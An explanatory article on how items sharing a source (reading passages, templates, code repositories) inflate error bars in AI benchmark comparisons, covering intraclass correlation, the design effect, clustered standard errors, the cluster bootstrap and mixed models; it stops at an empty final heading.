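# Scoring clustered benchmark items jointly: does it reduce variance when AI models are compared?

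## Benchmarks whose items share a source

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The result is usually the share of questions a system got right, and careful reports include an error bar. The simplest formula for that error bar treats each question as independent evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption because several of their questions come from the same text, template or body of code.

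Reading tests show the problem most plainly. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected English exams for Chinese middle-school and high-school students and printed one passage as a sample. In it, a letter arrives in an English village for Alice Brown at a time when the receiver paid the postage. She looks at the envelope and hands it back, saying she has no money. After Sir Rowland Hill pays for her, she admits that she no longer needs the letter, because her fiancé Tom had told her he would put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. This leads Hill to plan cheap postage paid by the sender, and the first stamp, the Penny Black, comes out in 1840. Five multiple-choice questions about the passage ask where the first stamp was made, why Alice handed the letter back, what her words reveal, who thought of using stamps, and what the high postage led people to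 do.

Three of the five questions depend on understanding that Alice had read Tom's message off the envelope without paying. A reader who misses this will probably say that she returned the letter for want of money (one of the wrong options), and will then have trouble seeing that Tom had explained the signs beforehand, or that high postage drove people to avoid paying it. A reader who understands it can answer all three with little further effort. Five questions on unrelated passages would have given five separate chances to find out whether an AI system can follow a story, but here the chances overlap. If a system always got all five right or all five wrong, any one question would be as informative as the whole set. Results on real passages fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence.

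An item is one scored question or task. Its source is the document, template, seed question or code repository it was made from, and a cluster is all the items in a benchmark that share a source.

### Where clusters come from

Reading passages are the oldest kind of shared source. RACE has 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, about 3.5 per passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, lists DROP, QuAC and SQuAD as reading benchmarks built the same way. Items can also share a scientific paper. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about cell biology, has 6,077 items from 1,080 papers.

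Translation also produces clusters. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in several languages, and Miller counts 2,500 items in 250 clusters. The ten versions of a problem require the same arithmetic, so a system that fails a problem in Bengali has a fair chance of failing it in Swahili too.

A template can turn one question into any number of benchmark items. GSM-Symbolic takes grade-school word problems from GSM8K and replaces the names and numbers with blanks that a program fills in. According to Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, it has 250 templates with 50 released variants of each. All 250 templates come from just 100 original questions, rewritten at up to three levels of difficulty, so treating each template as a separate source still counts some related items as unrelated. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues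 (2026) used 100 templates in 15 languages, with 20 variants of each template per language, to make 30,000 items. Each item shares its template with 19 others in its own language and 280 in the other fourteen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety testers also generate their attack prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, so the number of prompts overstates the information in the results.

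In programming benchmarks, the shared source is often a code repository, which holds the files of one software project. SWE-bench tests whether a system can resolve real issues in such projects. Its widely used Verified version has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. The clusters are very uneven, since three repositories have 40 or more tasks each and two have fewer than five each.

Results on benchmark items can be correlated for reasons other than a shared source. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that performance is correlated across the prompts of major benchmarks, and that similarity of meaning and common points of failure partly explain this. Accounting for the correlations could change which system ranked higher. Clusters with a known source are easier to handle because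 the benchmark's maker can label them.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The loss of information depends on how alike the results within a cluster are. Suppose that a system's score on an item is the sum of an overall mean, a shift that all items of the cluster share, and a remainder peculiar to the item. Write σ_b² for the variance of the shared shift (b for "between clusters") and σ_w² for the variance of the remainder (w for "within"). The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

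ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* (Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) gives this definition for students taught in groups, where classmates correspond to items. When ρ = 1, all members of a cluster have the same score, and when ρ = 0, cluster membership makes no difference. Under the additive description above, ρ is also the correlation between two items in the same cluster, because they have only the shared shift in common, so its variance is their covariance.

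When items are marked right or wrong, ρ translates directly into probabilities. If a system gets 60% of items right on a benchmark with ρ = 0.3, its chance of answering a question correctly rises to 72% when it has got another question on the same passage right, and falls to 42% when it has got that other question wrong. Measured values of ρ range from a few hundredths, in Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified with items grouped by repository, to about 0.9 in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), whose questions on industrial maintenance were generated from shared rules.

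The effect on the error bar follows from the variance of a mean. Let every score have variance σ² = σ_b² + σ_w², and let a cluster have m items. The variance of the sum of the m scores is the sum of all entries in their m-by-m table of covariances. The diagonal contributes m variances of σ² each. Off the diagonal there are m(m − 1) entries, one for every ordered pair of different items, and each is ρσ². For the five questions on Alice's letter that makes five variances and twenty covariances, which is why even a moderate ρ matters. Dividing the sum by m² gives the variance of the cluster's mean score:

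Var(cluster mean) = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same expression to human ratings of AI answers. Now let the benchmark have k clusters of m items, n = km items in all, with nothing in common between one cluster and the next. The mean over the benchmark is the average of k independent cluster means, so its variance is smaller by a factor of k:

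Var(benchmark mean) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that n independent items would give. The term in brackets is the design effect, which Qiu credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise mean.

For example, a benchmark with 100 items in 20 clusters of five and ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so it provides about as much information as 45 independent items (100 / 2.2). If a system gets 60% of the items right, the formula for independent items gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The true standard error is √2.2 times as large, or 7.3 points, which widens a 95% interval from about ±10 points to ±14. Clusters of this size are fairly common. One part of *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of AI systems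 that grade other systems' work, has 250 items on 50 topics.

Writing more questions on the same 20 passages helps very little. With 25 questions on each, 500 in all, the effective sample size would be 61, and adding more questions could never raise it above 20 / 0.3, or about 67. A hundred questions on a hundred different passages would have an effective sample size of 100. When ρ is substantial, an evaluator with a fixed budget will nearly always gain more from adding sources than from adding questions on the same ones.

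The formula assumes clusters of equal size. When sizes vary a little, Dreyhaupt and colleagues allow the average size in place of m, and they suggest the largest cluster's size as the cautious choice. That choice would be very cautious for SWE-bench, whose cluster sizes differ widely. An effective sample size also describes only variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that using it in the exact formulas for counts of successes, as if there really had been 45 questions, is only a first approximation.

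### Three things a score can estimate

The figure of 45 applies when the goal is to estimate how the system would do on passages outside the benchmark. Other purposes need different error bars, and much confusion about clustering comes from not stating the purpose.

The main distinction comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. When items are clustered, "similar" can mean new items from the same sources, such as further questions on Alice's letter or further variants of a GSM-Symbolic template, or items from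 new sources, such as questions on passages that nobody has yet chosen. Together with the fixed set, there are three possible targets of inference, each affected by different chance factors.

When a score is meant to describe performance on exactly these items, it varies only because an AI system that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A system that always gave the same answers would have no error bar, however strongly the items were correlated. When the score is meant to generalize to new items from the same sources, the choice of items adds variation. Generalizing to new sources adds further variation from the choice of sources, and this source variation makes the design effect greater than one.

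A variance formula that Qiu takes over from survey sampling has a separate term for each of these accidents. It multiplies the term for sources by the fraction of the available sources that the sample left out, and treats the term for items in the same way. When the benchmark already contains every source of interest, the source term therefore disappears. When the sources of interest are practically endless, it counts in full. To see what this does to the example of 100 items, split the within-cluster variance σ_w² into a part for differences between items, σ_i², and a part for the luck of a single attempt, σ_a², and suppose for illustration that the two are equal. With 60% right and ρ = 0.3, the three error bars are these:

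| Target | What varies by chance | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly these 100 items | attempts | σ_a² / n | 2.9 points |
| New items from the same 20 sources | attempts and items | (σ_i² + σ_a²) / n | 4.1 points |
| Items from new sources | attempts, items and sources | σ_b² / k + (σ_i² + σ_a²) / n | 7.3 points |

The formula for independent items gave 4.9 points, which is too wide for conclusions about the existing sources alone and too narrow for generalizing to other sources.

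NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, compares intervals for a selection of the 22 language models it tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The usual formula gave wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than necessary. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report that gives only one number with one error bar does not let readers distinguish between these two results.

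Most people who consult a benchmark want the widest of the three intervals. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, will use it on its own code, which is in none of SWE-bench's 12 repositories. A developer checking whether last week's change broke anything on a fixed test is an exception. The target also determines what counts as a source. The 30,000 items of *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* form 100 clusters by template, which is the right count for a claim about new problems in those languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues also predict how well a system will do in a language for which they have no results. For that prediction the items form 15 clusters, one per language, and the large number of templates does not make up for having so few languages.

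### Paired differences, cross-validation and the log score

Comparing two AI systems usually requires only the error bar of the difference between their scores. When both have answered the same items, one can subtract their scores item by item and average these paired differences. The variance of that average is the sum of the variances of the two systems' mean scores minus twice their covariance. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, it is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Pairing also removes the part of the clustering that affects both systems equally, such as a difficult passage that lowers both scores by the same amount. *Who Gets Named* (2026) gives an example in which four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258, for a design effect of 5.9.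 But because every model answered every prompt, sharing prompts made comparisons between models more precise, and widening their error bars by the design effect would have moved them in the wrong direction. The ρ that matters for a comparison is the intraclass correlation of the paired differences. It can still be large enough to make the comparison much less precise when one system is better on some sources and worse on others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed it for nine pairs of closely ranked systems on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with school and university subjects as the clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between those two systems lay mostly in particular subjects.

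Cross-validation is a method for judging statistical models, meaning models that an analyst fits to data and that then give probabilities for data they have not seen. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine, scores its predictions for the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. The model with the best total score is chosen. If the data have clusters, a random division will put some questions on Alice's letter in the fitting data and others in the held-out data. The fitted model can then reflect the difficulty of that passage, which improves its predictions for the held-out questions, so its score can overstate how well it would predict results on new passages. A grouped split avoids this by keeping each cluster entirely in either the fitting data or the held-out data. An AI system under test is normally not refitted in this way, because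 its developers trained it beforehand and the same trained system answers every item.

Cross-validation needs a way to score probabilistic predictions, and the standard one is the log score. It is the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density if the outcome is continuous, like temperature. A forecaster who gave 80% to the event that occurred gets ln 0.8 = −0.22. One who gave it 50% gets −0.69, and one who gave it 1% gets −4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. On average, forecasters score best by stating the true probabilities. Marking answers right or wrong is much cruder, because it doesn't record how probable anyone thought the result was.

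### The question

In time series and spatial data, neighbouring observations depend on each other much as questions on one passage do. Statisticians in those fields have tried holding out a whole block of neighbours and giving it a single log score, based on the predicted joint distribution of everything in the block. They showed that cross-validation can pick the better of two statistical models more reliably this way than by adding up a separate log score for each observation. Scoring each cluster of benchmark items as a unit might similarly make the comparison of two AI systems less noisy relative to the gap between them, so that the worse system comes out ahead less often. But the result does not carry over automatically, because it concerns fitted models that issue probability distributions, whereas the usual benchmark marks the answers of already trained AI systems right or wrong.

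"Scoring a cluster jointly" can also mean several things. Suppose a system answers four of the five questions on Alice's letter correctly. Averaging within the cluster gives it 0.8. *OmniVCBench* reports a score of this kind, averaging within each paper and then weighting every paper equally. When all clusters are the same size, this score equals the ordinary mean over items, so it cannot make the comparison less noisy. When sizes differ, it changes how much each source counts, and perhaps what the score estimates. All-or-nothing marking gives the system 0, the same score as a system that got every question wrong. A joint log score would depend on the probability that a prediction had assigned to this particular pattern of four right answers and one wrong. That prediction has to be supplied separately, because the five marks do not contain one.

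## Scoring item by item and correcting the error bar

In most published comparisons of AI systems, evaluators score each item separately, average each system's scores over all items, and subtract one average from the other. Some treat the items as independent and calculate the error bar from the spread of the item scores alone. Others follow Miller, who kept the same average but adjusted its standard error for items that share a source.

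Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 reading questions, five on each of 20 passages. Only A is right on 19 questions, only B is right on 7, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 74. The paired difference is 1 on 19 questions, −1 on 7 and 0 on the rest. A leads by 12 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Suppose also that the intraclass correlation ρ of the differences is 0.3.

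### The case for treating items as independent

If the items are independent, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Here that is 0.5 / √100, or 5.0 points. The gap is z = 12 / 5.0 = 2.4 standard errors from zero, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied this kind of paired analysis to all pairs of systems on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results. The variance of the paired differences was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either system. A reader can therefore estimate the error bar of a comparison without seeing the individual answers. For two systems near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the error bar is about 2.2 points. But this calculation treats the tasks as independent, although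 they come from 12 repositories.

There are good arguments for doing this in some cases. The goal may be to measure performance on a fixed set of items, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. The only randomness that matters then is in the system's answers, and it is independent across items if the system answers each one in a separate run. Wang adds that most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability that goes beyond their own questions, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

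Pairing the two systems' scores on each item removes the difficulty that a passage has for both systems. If neither system has particular strengths on particular passages, the score differences within a passage then have no reason to resemble each other, and the simple formula is correct even when some passages are far harder than others. AI systems tend to find the same things difficult. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems in the tasks they could complete.

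Randomness in a system's answers also limits how much clustering can matter. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a system gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is independent across items, so only data noise can be correlated within a cluster, and ρ cannot exceed data noise's share of the total variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, which makes data noise less than a fifth of the variance. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of that from prediction noise, which puts ρ below 0.03. With five items per cluster, this correlation would add at most about 11% to the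 variance.

This limit is less reassuring when clusters are large. SWE-bench Verified averages about 42 tasks per repository, and at that size a ρ of 0.027 more than doubles the variance. Averaging several attempts at each question, as Wang recommends for most controlled experiments, reduces the luck in the scores but raises the limit, which gives evaluators more reason to worry about clusters. In the SWE-bench comparison, averaging 36 attempts would make the two kinds of noise equal, and ρ could then be as high as 0.5.

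The share of variance that comes from differences between questions varies widely from one comparison to another. The job-search company Indeed compared each model's scores on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro with and without an instruction to think step by step. For Qwen 3 8B, about 2% of the variance of the paired differences was between questions, and the rest was variation from run to run. For Gemma 3 12B, where the instruction raised the score by 42 points, the share between questions was 89%. Clustering by source could therefore have had a large effect on single-run results for Gemma, but hardly any on those for Qwen.

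The independence assumption fails when A is better on some sources and B on others. In the example of 20 passages, ρ = 0.3 could arise because A leads by 39 points on half of all such passages and trails by 15 on the other half. A random draw of 20 will often contain more passages from one half than the other. If 12 favour A and 8 favour B, the measured gap rises by 5.4 points. The formula for independent items treats five questions on a passage that suits A as five independent pieces of evidence that A is better. If two systems were equally good overall but the gap between them varied this much across passages, the usual test would find a significant difference in about 19% of comparisons instead of 5%.

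### The clustered standard error

Miller's remedy comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to deal with students in the same school or workers in the same state. Write s_ic for a system's score on item i of cluster c, s̄ for its mean score over all n items, and SE_naive for the standard error that assumes independence. The clustered standard error is then

SE_clustered² = SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

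The first term on the right is the variance for independent items. The triple sum covers every ordered pair of different items within each cluster and adds up the products of their scores' deviations from the mean. A product is positive when both scores are on the same side of the mean and negative when they are on opposite sides. Pairs from different clusters do not appear, because Miller assumes that the clusters were drawn independently. Dividing by n² turns a variance of the total score into a variance of the mean.

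The triple sum estimates the same covariances that produced the design effect (twenty for a passage with five questions), but the analyst no longer has to assume one value of ρ or one cluster size. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the formula still targets the right variance when some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not. If items in a cluster are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the corrected error is close to the naive one, and if they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

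Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, RACE-H (the high-school part of RACE) and MGSM. The last column below, which follows from the ratio of the two errors, shows how often a supposed 95% interval would contain the true score if an analyst ignored the clusters.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
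| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 92% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |

Solving the design-effect formula for ρ, assuming equal cluster sizes within each benchmark, gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. DROP has both the highest correlation and the largest clusters, with about 16 questions per passage. The RACE-H result gives some support to treating items as independent, since ignoring the passages there would have done little harm. It also suggests that ρ should not be guessed from how similar the questions look. The questions about Alice's letter overlap a good deal, yet across RACE-H, success on one question was only weakly related to success on another about the same passage. Miller was more concerned about reading benchmarks in general, and judged that the intervals Meta had published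 for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow.

These ratios describe the score of one system at a time. To compare two systems, Miller applies the same method to the paired differences. Let d_ic be A's score minus B's on item i of cluster c, and d̄ the mean of these differences. The paired clustered standard error is

SE_paired,clustered = (1/n) √[ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) ]

Here the sums also include each item paired with itself, so they contain both the item variances and the covariances, and no separate naive term is needed. The covariances now measure one system's tendency to do better on particular sources, which the independence assumption leaves out.

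### A cluster as one observation

The double sum within a cluster has a simpler form. Multiplying every deviation by every other deviation, and by itself, and then adding up the products is the same as adding up the deviations and squaring the total:

Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) = [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]²

The paired clustered variance is therefore the sum of the squared cluster totals, divided by n². For example, suppose the mean difference is 0.12, and a passage has three questions that only A gets right and two on which the systems tie. The deviations are 0.88 three times and −0.12 twice, which add up to 2.40, and the square of that total is 5.76. The sum of the five squared deviations is only 2.35. The remaining 3.41 comes from multiplying the deviations of different questions together, and it is positive because the passage as a whole favoured A.

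On another passage, A alone might be right on one question and B alone on another, with ties on the remaining three. The deviations are then 0.88, −1.12 and −0.12 three times, which add up to −0.60. Squaring that sum gives 0.36, much less than the 2.07 from squaring each deviation separately and adding the squares. If most passages were like this one, the clustered error would be smaller than the naive error.

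Now suppose that every cluster has m items and that there are k clusters. The total for a cluster is m times the distance between the cluster's mean difference D_c and the overall mean d̄. Since n = km, the number of items per cluster cancels:

SE_paired,clustered² = (1/k²) Σ_c (D_c − d̄)²

This is the ordinary standard error of an average of k numbers, except that it omits the small-sample correction, which replaces k² with k(k − 1) and raises the error by less than 3% when k = 20. An analyst who averages the differences within each passage and treats the 20 averages as the data will get the same gap between A and B, and almost the same error bar, as one who uses Miller's formula on all 100 items.

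When clusters are equal in size, averaging each cluster is therefore the same method as scoring item by item with a clustered standard error. In the example, the standard error rises from 5.0 points to 5.0 × √2.2 = 7.4, and z falls from 2.4 to 1.6. The 95% interval for A's lead was about 2 to 22 points and is now about −3 to 27, which includes zero.

This correction makes the standard error more accurate but does not reduce the uncertainty in the measured gap. A still leads by 12 points and still ranks first. The worse system also wins just as often, because that depends on how much the measured gap actually varies from one set of passages to another. If A's true lead were 12 points, B would come out ahead on about 5% of such benchmarks, whichever formula the evaluator used. The naive standard error would imply less than 1%.

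To plan a larger benchmark, an evaluator can use Miller's formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size, which also has a version adjusted for clusters. With differences as variable as those in the example, an evaluator would need about 136 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 12 points at the usual threshold. With five questions per passage and ρ = 0.3, they would need about 300 questions on 60 passages.

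The correction changes the standard error but not the estimate, so its omission is easy to miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, includes an experiment with 5,200 graded answers but only eight distinct prompts, counting paraphrases as the same prompt. Treating the answers as independent would have given the same average but a standard error up to 25 times too small if answers to the same prompt were perfectly correlated. According to its statistical appendix, readers cannot easily spot this error from the results, so the paper fixes the prompt as the unit of analysis from the start.

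### The cluster bootstrap

An evaluator can also find the standard error by simulation. The bootstrap treats the data at hand as a stand-in for the population and repeatedly draws new samples from it. The cluster version, applied to the 20 passages, works like this:

1. Compute the paired difference on every item and group the differences by passage.
2. Draw 20 passages at random from the 20, putting each one back before the next draw. Each passage brings all five of its differences, so some passages appear more than once and, on average, about seven do not appear at all.
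3. Average the 100 differences in the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error, and the range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% interval.

Drawing whole passages preserves the correlation within each one, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate it. Drawing 100 separate items instead would break up the passages, and the standard error would return to the naive 5.0 points. Working with differences keeps A's and B's answers to the same question together. With clusters of equal size and enough repetitions, the standard error is the same as the one from Miller's paired clustered formula, because both measure the spread of the 20 passage averages.

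Indeed's simulations, which treated five runs on the same input as a cluster and used 200 inputs, are consistent with this. The cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and were 5.92 points wide on average, compared with 94.7% and 5.94 points for a formula based on the cluster averages. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary except with complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Indeed prefers it because the same procedure works for skewed or nonlinear measures, such as average cost or agreement beyond chance. Neither method makes up for having few clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that clustered standard errors can fail in small samples.

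Software for the cluster bootstrap is now easy to get. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters, meant for repeated answers to one question or items that share a passage. But the library's standard functions for comparing two systems work item by item. The permutation test, for example, randomly flips the sign of each paired difference to estimate how large a gap could arise if the systems were interchangeable. For clustered items, it would have to flip all the differences on a passage together. The standard comparison therefore does not account for shared passages when it is run on a reading benchmark.

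This weakens Chandrahas's claim about a ranking of nine systems on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring systems were not statistically significant. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound, because the individual answers were not public, which ruled out a more sensitive paired test. But if the paired differences on related questions are positively correlated, the true standard errors are larger than a paired test that assumes independent items would show, and more than three gaps could be uncertain.

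METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, resamples by source in its best-known measurements, which estimate a system's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) described a collection of about 230 tasks in some 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. To get an interval, METR draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve that relates success to task length. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 such samples in the original study. Miller allows the bootstrap for complicated estimators like this one, which comes from a fitted curve rather than an average. METR also gives tasks from large families less weight, which changes the estimate as well as its error bar.

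The intervals are very wide. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the collection, cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five long research tasks.

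METR's procedure may make the intervals somewhat too wide. When Indeed resampled runs within each resampled input, the intervals were 31% wider than those of the plain cluster bootstrap and contained the true value 98.9% of the time. Each input's average already includes random variation from its runs, so resampling the runs counts that variation roughly twice. On the 20 passages, resampling questions within each passage as well would raise the standard error from 7.4 to about 8.3 points. The excess width is smaller when the members of a cluster are very similar.

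These intervals also cannot show directly whether one system has a longer time horizon than another, because METR resamples separately for each system. Kwa and colleagues note that the errors are highly correlated between systems, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's estimate. A paired version would draw the same families for both systems each time and record the difference between their time horizons. That difference could be clear even when the separate intervals overlap heavily.

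### How the choice of items decides whether to cluster

An analyst could group the same 100 questions by passage, by topic or even by the letter of the correct answer, and each grouping could give a different clustered standard error. A standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if chance had produced a different sample, so the right calculation depends on how the sample was chosen. Correlation within a group does not by itself justify clustering by that group. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, therefore reject a common rule in economics, which is to cluster whenever it makes a noticeable difference, on the assumption that an unnecessary adjustment does no harm.

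They recognise two reasons for clustering. Either researchers sampled whole clusters and left out other clusters of interest, or they assigned a treatment to whole clusters, as when every farmer in a village gets the same seed. In a paired benchmark comparison, both systems answer every item, so only the sampling of sources matters. Assignment would matter too if an evaluator gave some passages to system A and different passages to system B.

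Let q be the proportion of the relevant sources that the benchmark's makers sampled, n_c the number of items that source c could supply, τ_c the true gap between A and B on that source, and τ the gap over all sources. In the analysis of Abadie and colleagues, sampling by cluster adds a term to the variance that is proportional to

(1 − q) Σ_c n_c² (τ_c − τ)²

The factor 1 − q is the one in Qiu's formula from survey sampling. The sum is zero if A's lead is the same on every source, in which case pairing removes the need to adjust. Otherwise, the correct variance is a weighted average of the variance for a complete set of sources and the clustered variance. The standard error of A's lead would be about 6.0 points if the 20 passages were half of all those that mattered, 4.2 if they were all of them, and 7.4 if they were a tiny fraction.

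In a simulation in an earlier version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), the population had 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment had an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. This is like a comparison in which each AI system wins on half of the sources. In a sample of about 100,000 units, drawn one by one from the whole population, the naive standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 such samples, the naive 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals always did because they were far too wide. But if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. Nobody could tell from the sample alone whether the 100 clusters were the whole population or a random selection from a larger one.

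The same thing happens with real data. The 2022 paper estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings from US census records on 2.6 million people in the 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. Clustering by state gave a standard error about 23 times the naive one. Most of that increase was unjustified, because the sample included every state. A new estimator that accounts for this gave a standard error about three times the naive one.

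For benchmarks, this means that an evaluator should cluster by the units that the makers sampled, if users care about other units of the same kind. RACE's passages are a small selection from all those that could appear in an English exam, so an evaluator making a claim about reading ability should cluster by passage. If the makers had collected whole exams with several passages each, the exam would be the better unit. Whether to cluster MMLU-Pro by subject depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped the items by subject and found a design effect of 31.5 for one pair of systems. Someone who wants to predict how the two compare in other fields should widen the error bar to account for this clustering, but someone who only wants to compare them on these subjects should not, because the benchmark already includes all of them.

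Even then, the calculation assumes that the benchmark's makers drew their sources at random, which they seldom do. One suggestion is to read the interval for a curated test set as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the items included. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 large open-source projects. Clustering by repository shows how much a comparison depends on those projects, but it cannot correct for how a company's private code differs from them.

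## Modelling the cluster effects

An analyst can include the dependence between answers in a statistical model of the results instead of correcting the error bar afterwards. The model has a separate term for each possible source of similarity between answers on the same passage, and one fit can cover any number of AI systems and clusters of any size. The fitted model also shows how much of the variation comes from passages and how much from single questions, whereas a clustered standard error gives only the total.

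### The terms of a mixed model

The usual tool is a mixed model. It combines fixed effects, such as the ability of each system under comparison, with random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a distribution. For the score of system a on item i of cluster c, a full version is

s_ica = μ + α_a + u_c + q_ic + g_ca + e_ica

Here μ is the average score, and α_a is the amount by which system a is better or worse than average. The other four terms are random, with mean zero and variances σ_u², σ_q², σ_g² and σ_e². For the questions on Alice's letter, they mean the following:

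- u_c, the cluster effect: the whole passage is easier or harder than most, for every system.
- q_ic, the item effect: one question is harder than the others on the passage, again for every system. The question of why Alice returned the letter has a tempting wrong option, for example.
- g_ca, the cluster-by-system interaction: one system does better or worse on this passage than its general ability and the passage's difficulty would suggest, perhaps because its training data covered postal history well.
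- e_ica, the remainder: the luck of a single attempt, and any trouble that one system has with one question.

Designers of school exams have long used a similar model. Answers to questions on the same passage tend to stay correlated even among students of equal ability, as *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) explains. A testlet is a small group of questions that share a passage. Testlet models attribute this correlation to an interaction between a person and a cluster of items, according to *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017). Here, g_ca is that interaction, with an AI system in place of the student.

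### Six systems on MMLU-Pro

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (August 2026), Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model without the interaction term to the answers of six openly available systems to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The 14 subjects were the clusters. The systems had similar accuracies, between 23.8% and 29.1%.

The first model had a term for the subject but none for the question. It gave the difference between any two systems a standard error of 0.0157 (1.57 percentage points), about what one would expect if the two had answered different questions. Adding a question term reduced the standard error to 0.0130, in line with the 0.0113 to 0.0140 from ordinary paired tests. This happened because differences in question difficulty no longer counted as residual variance, which fell from 0.183 to 0.127.

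Six systems form 15 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level creates many chances of a false positive. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems, at least one of the six pairwise tests found a difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033 here. In the paired tests, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. In the mixed model, only two were significant after the correction, because the third pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034. The mixed model estimates one remainder variance for all six systems and so gives every pair a standard error of 0.0130, while the paired test gave this pair 0.0127, just small enough to keep its difference significant.

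### What cancels in a comparison

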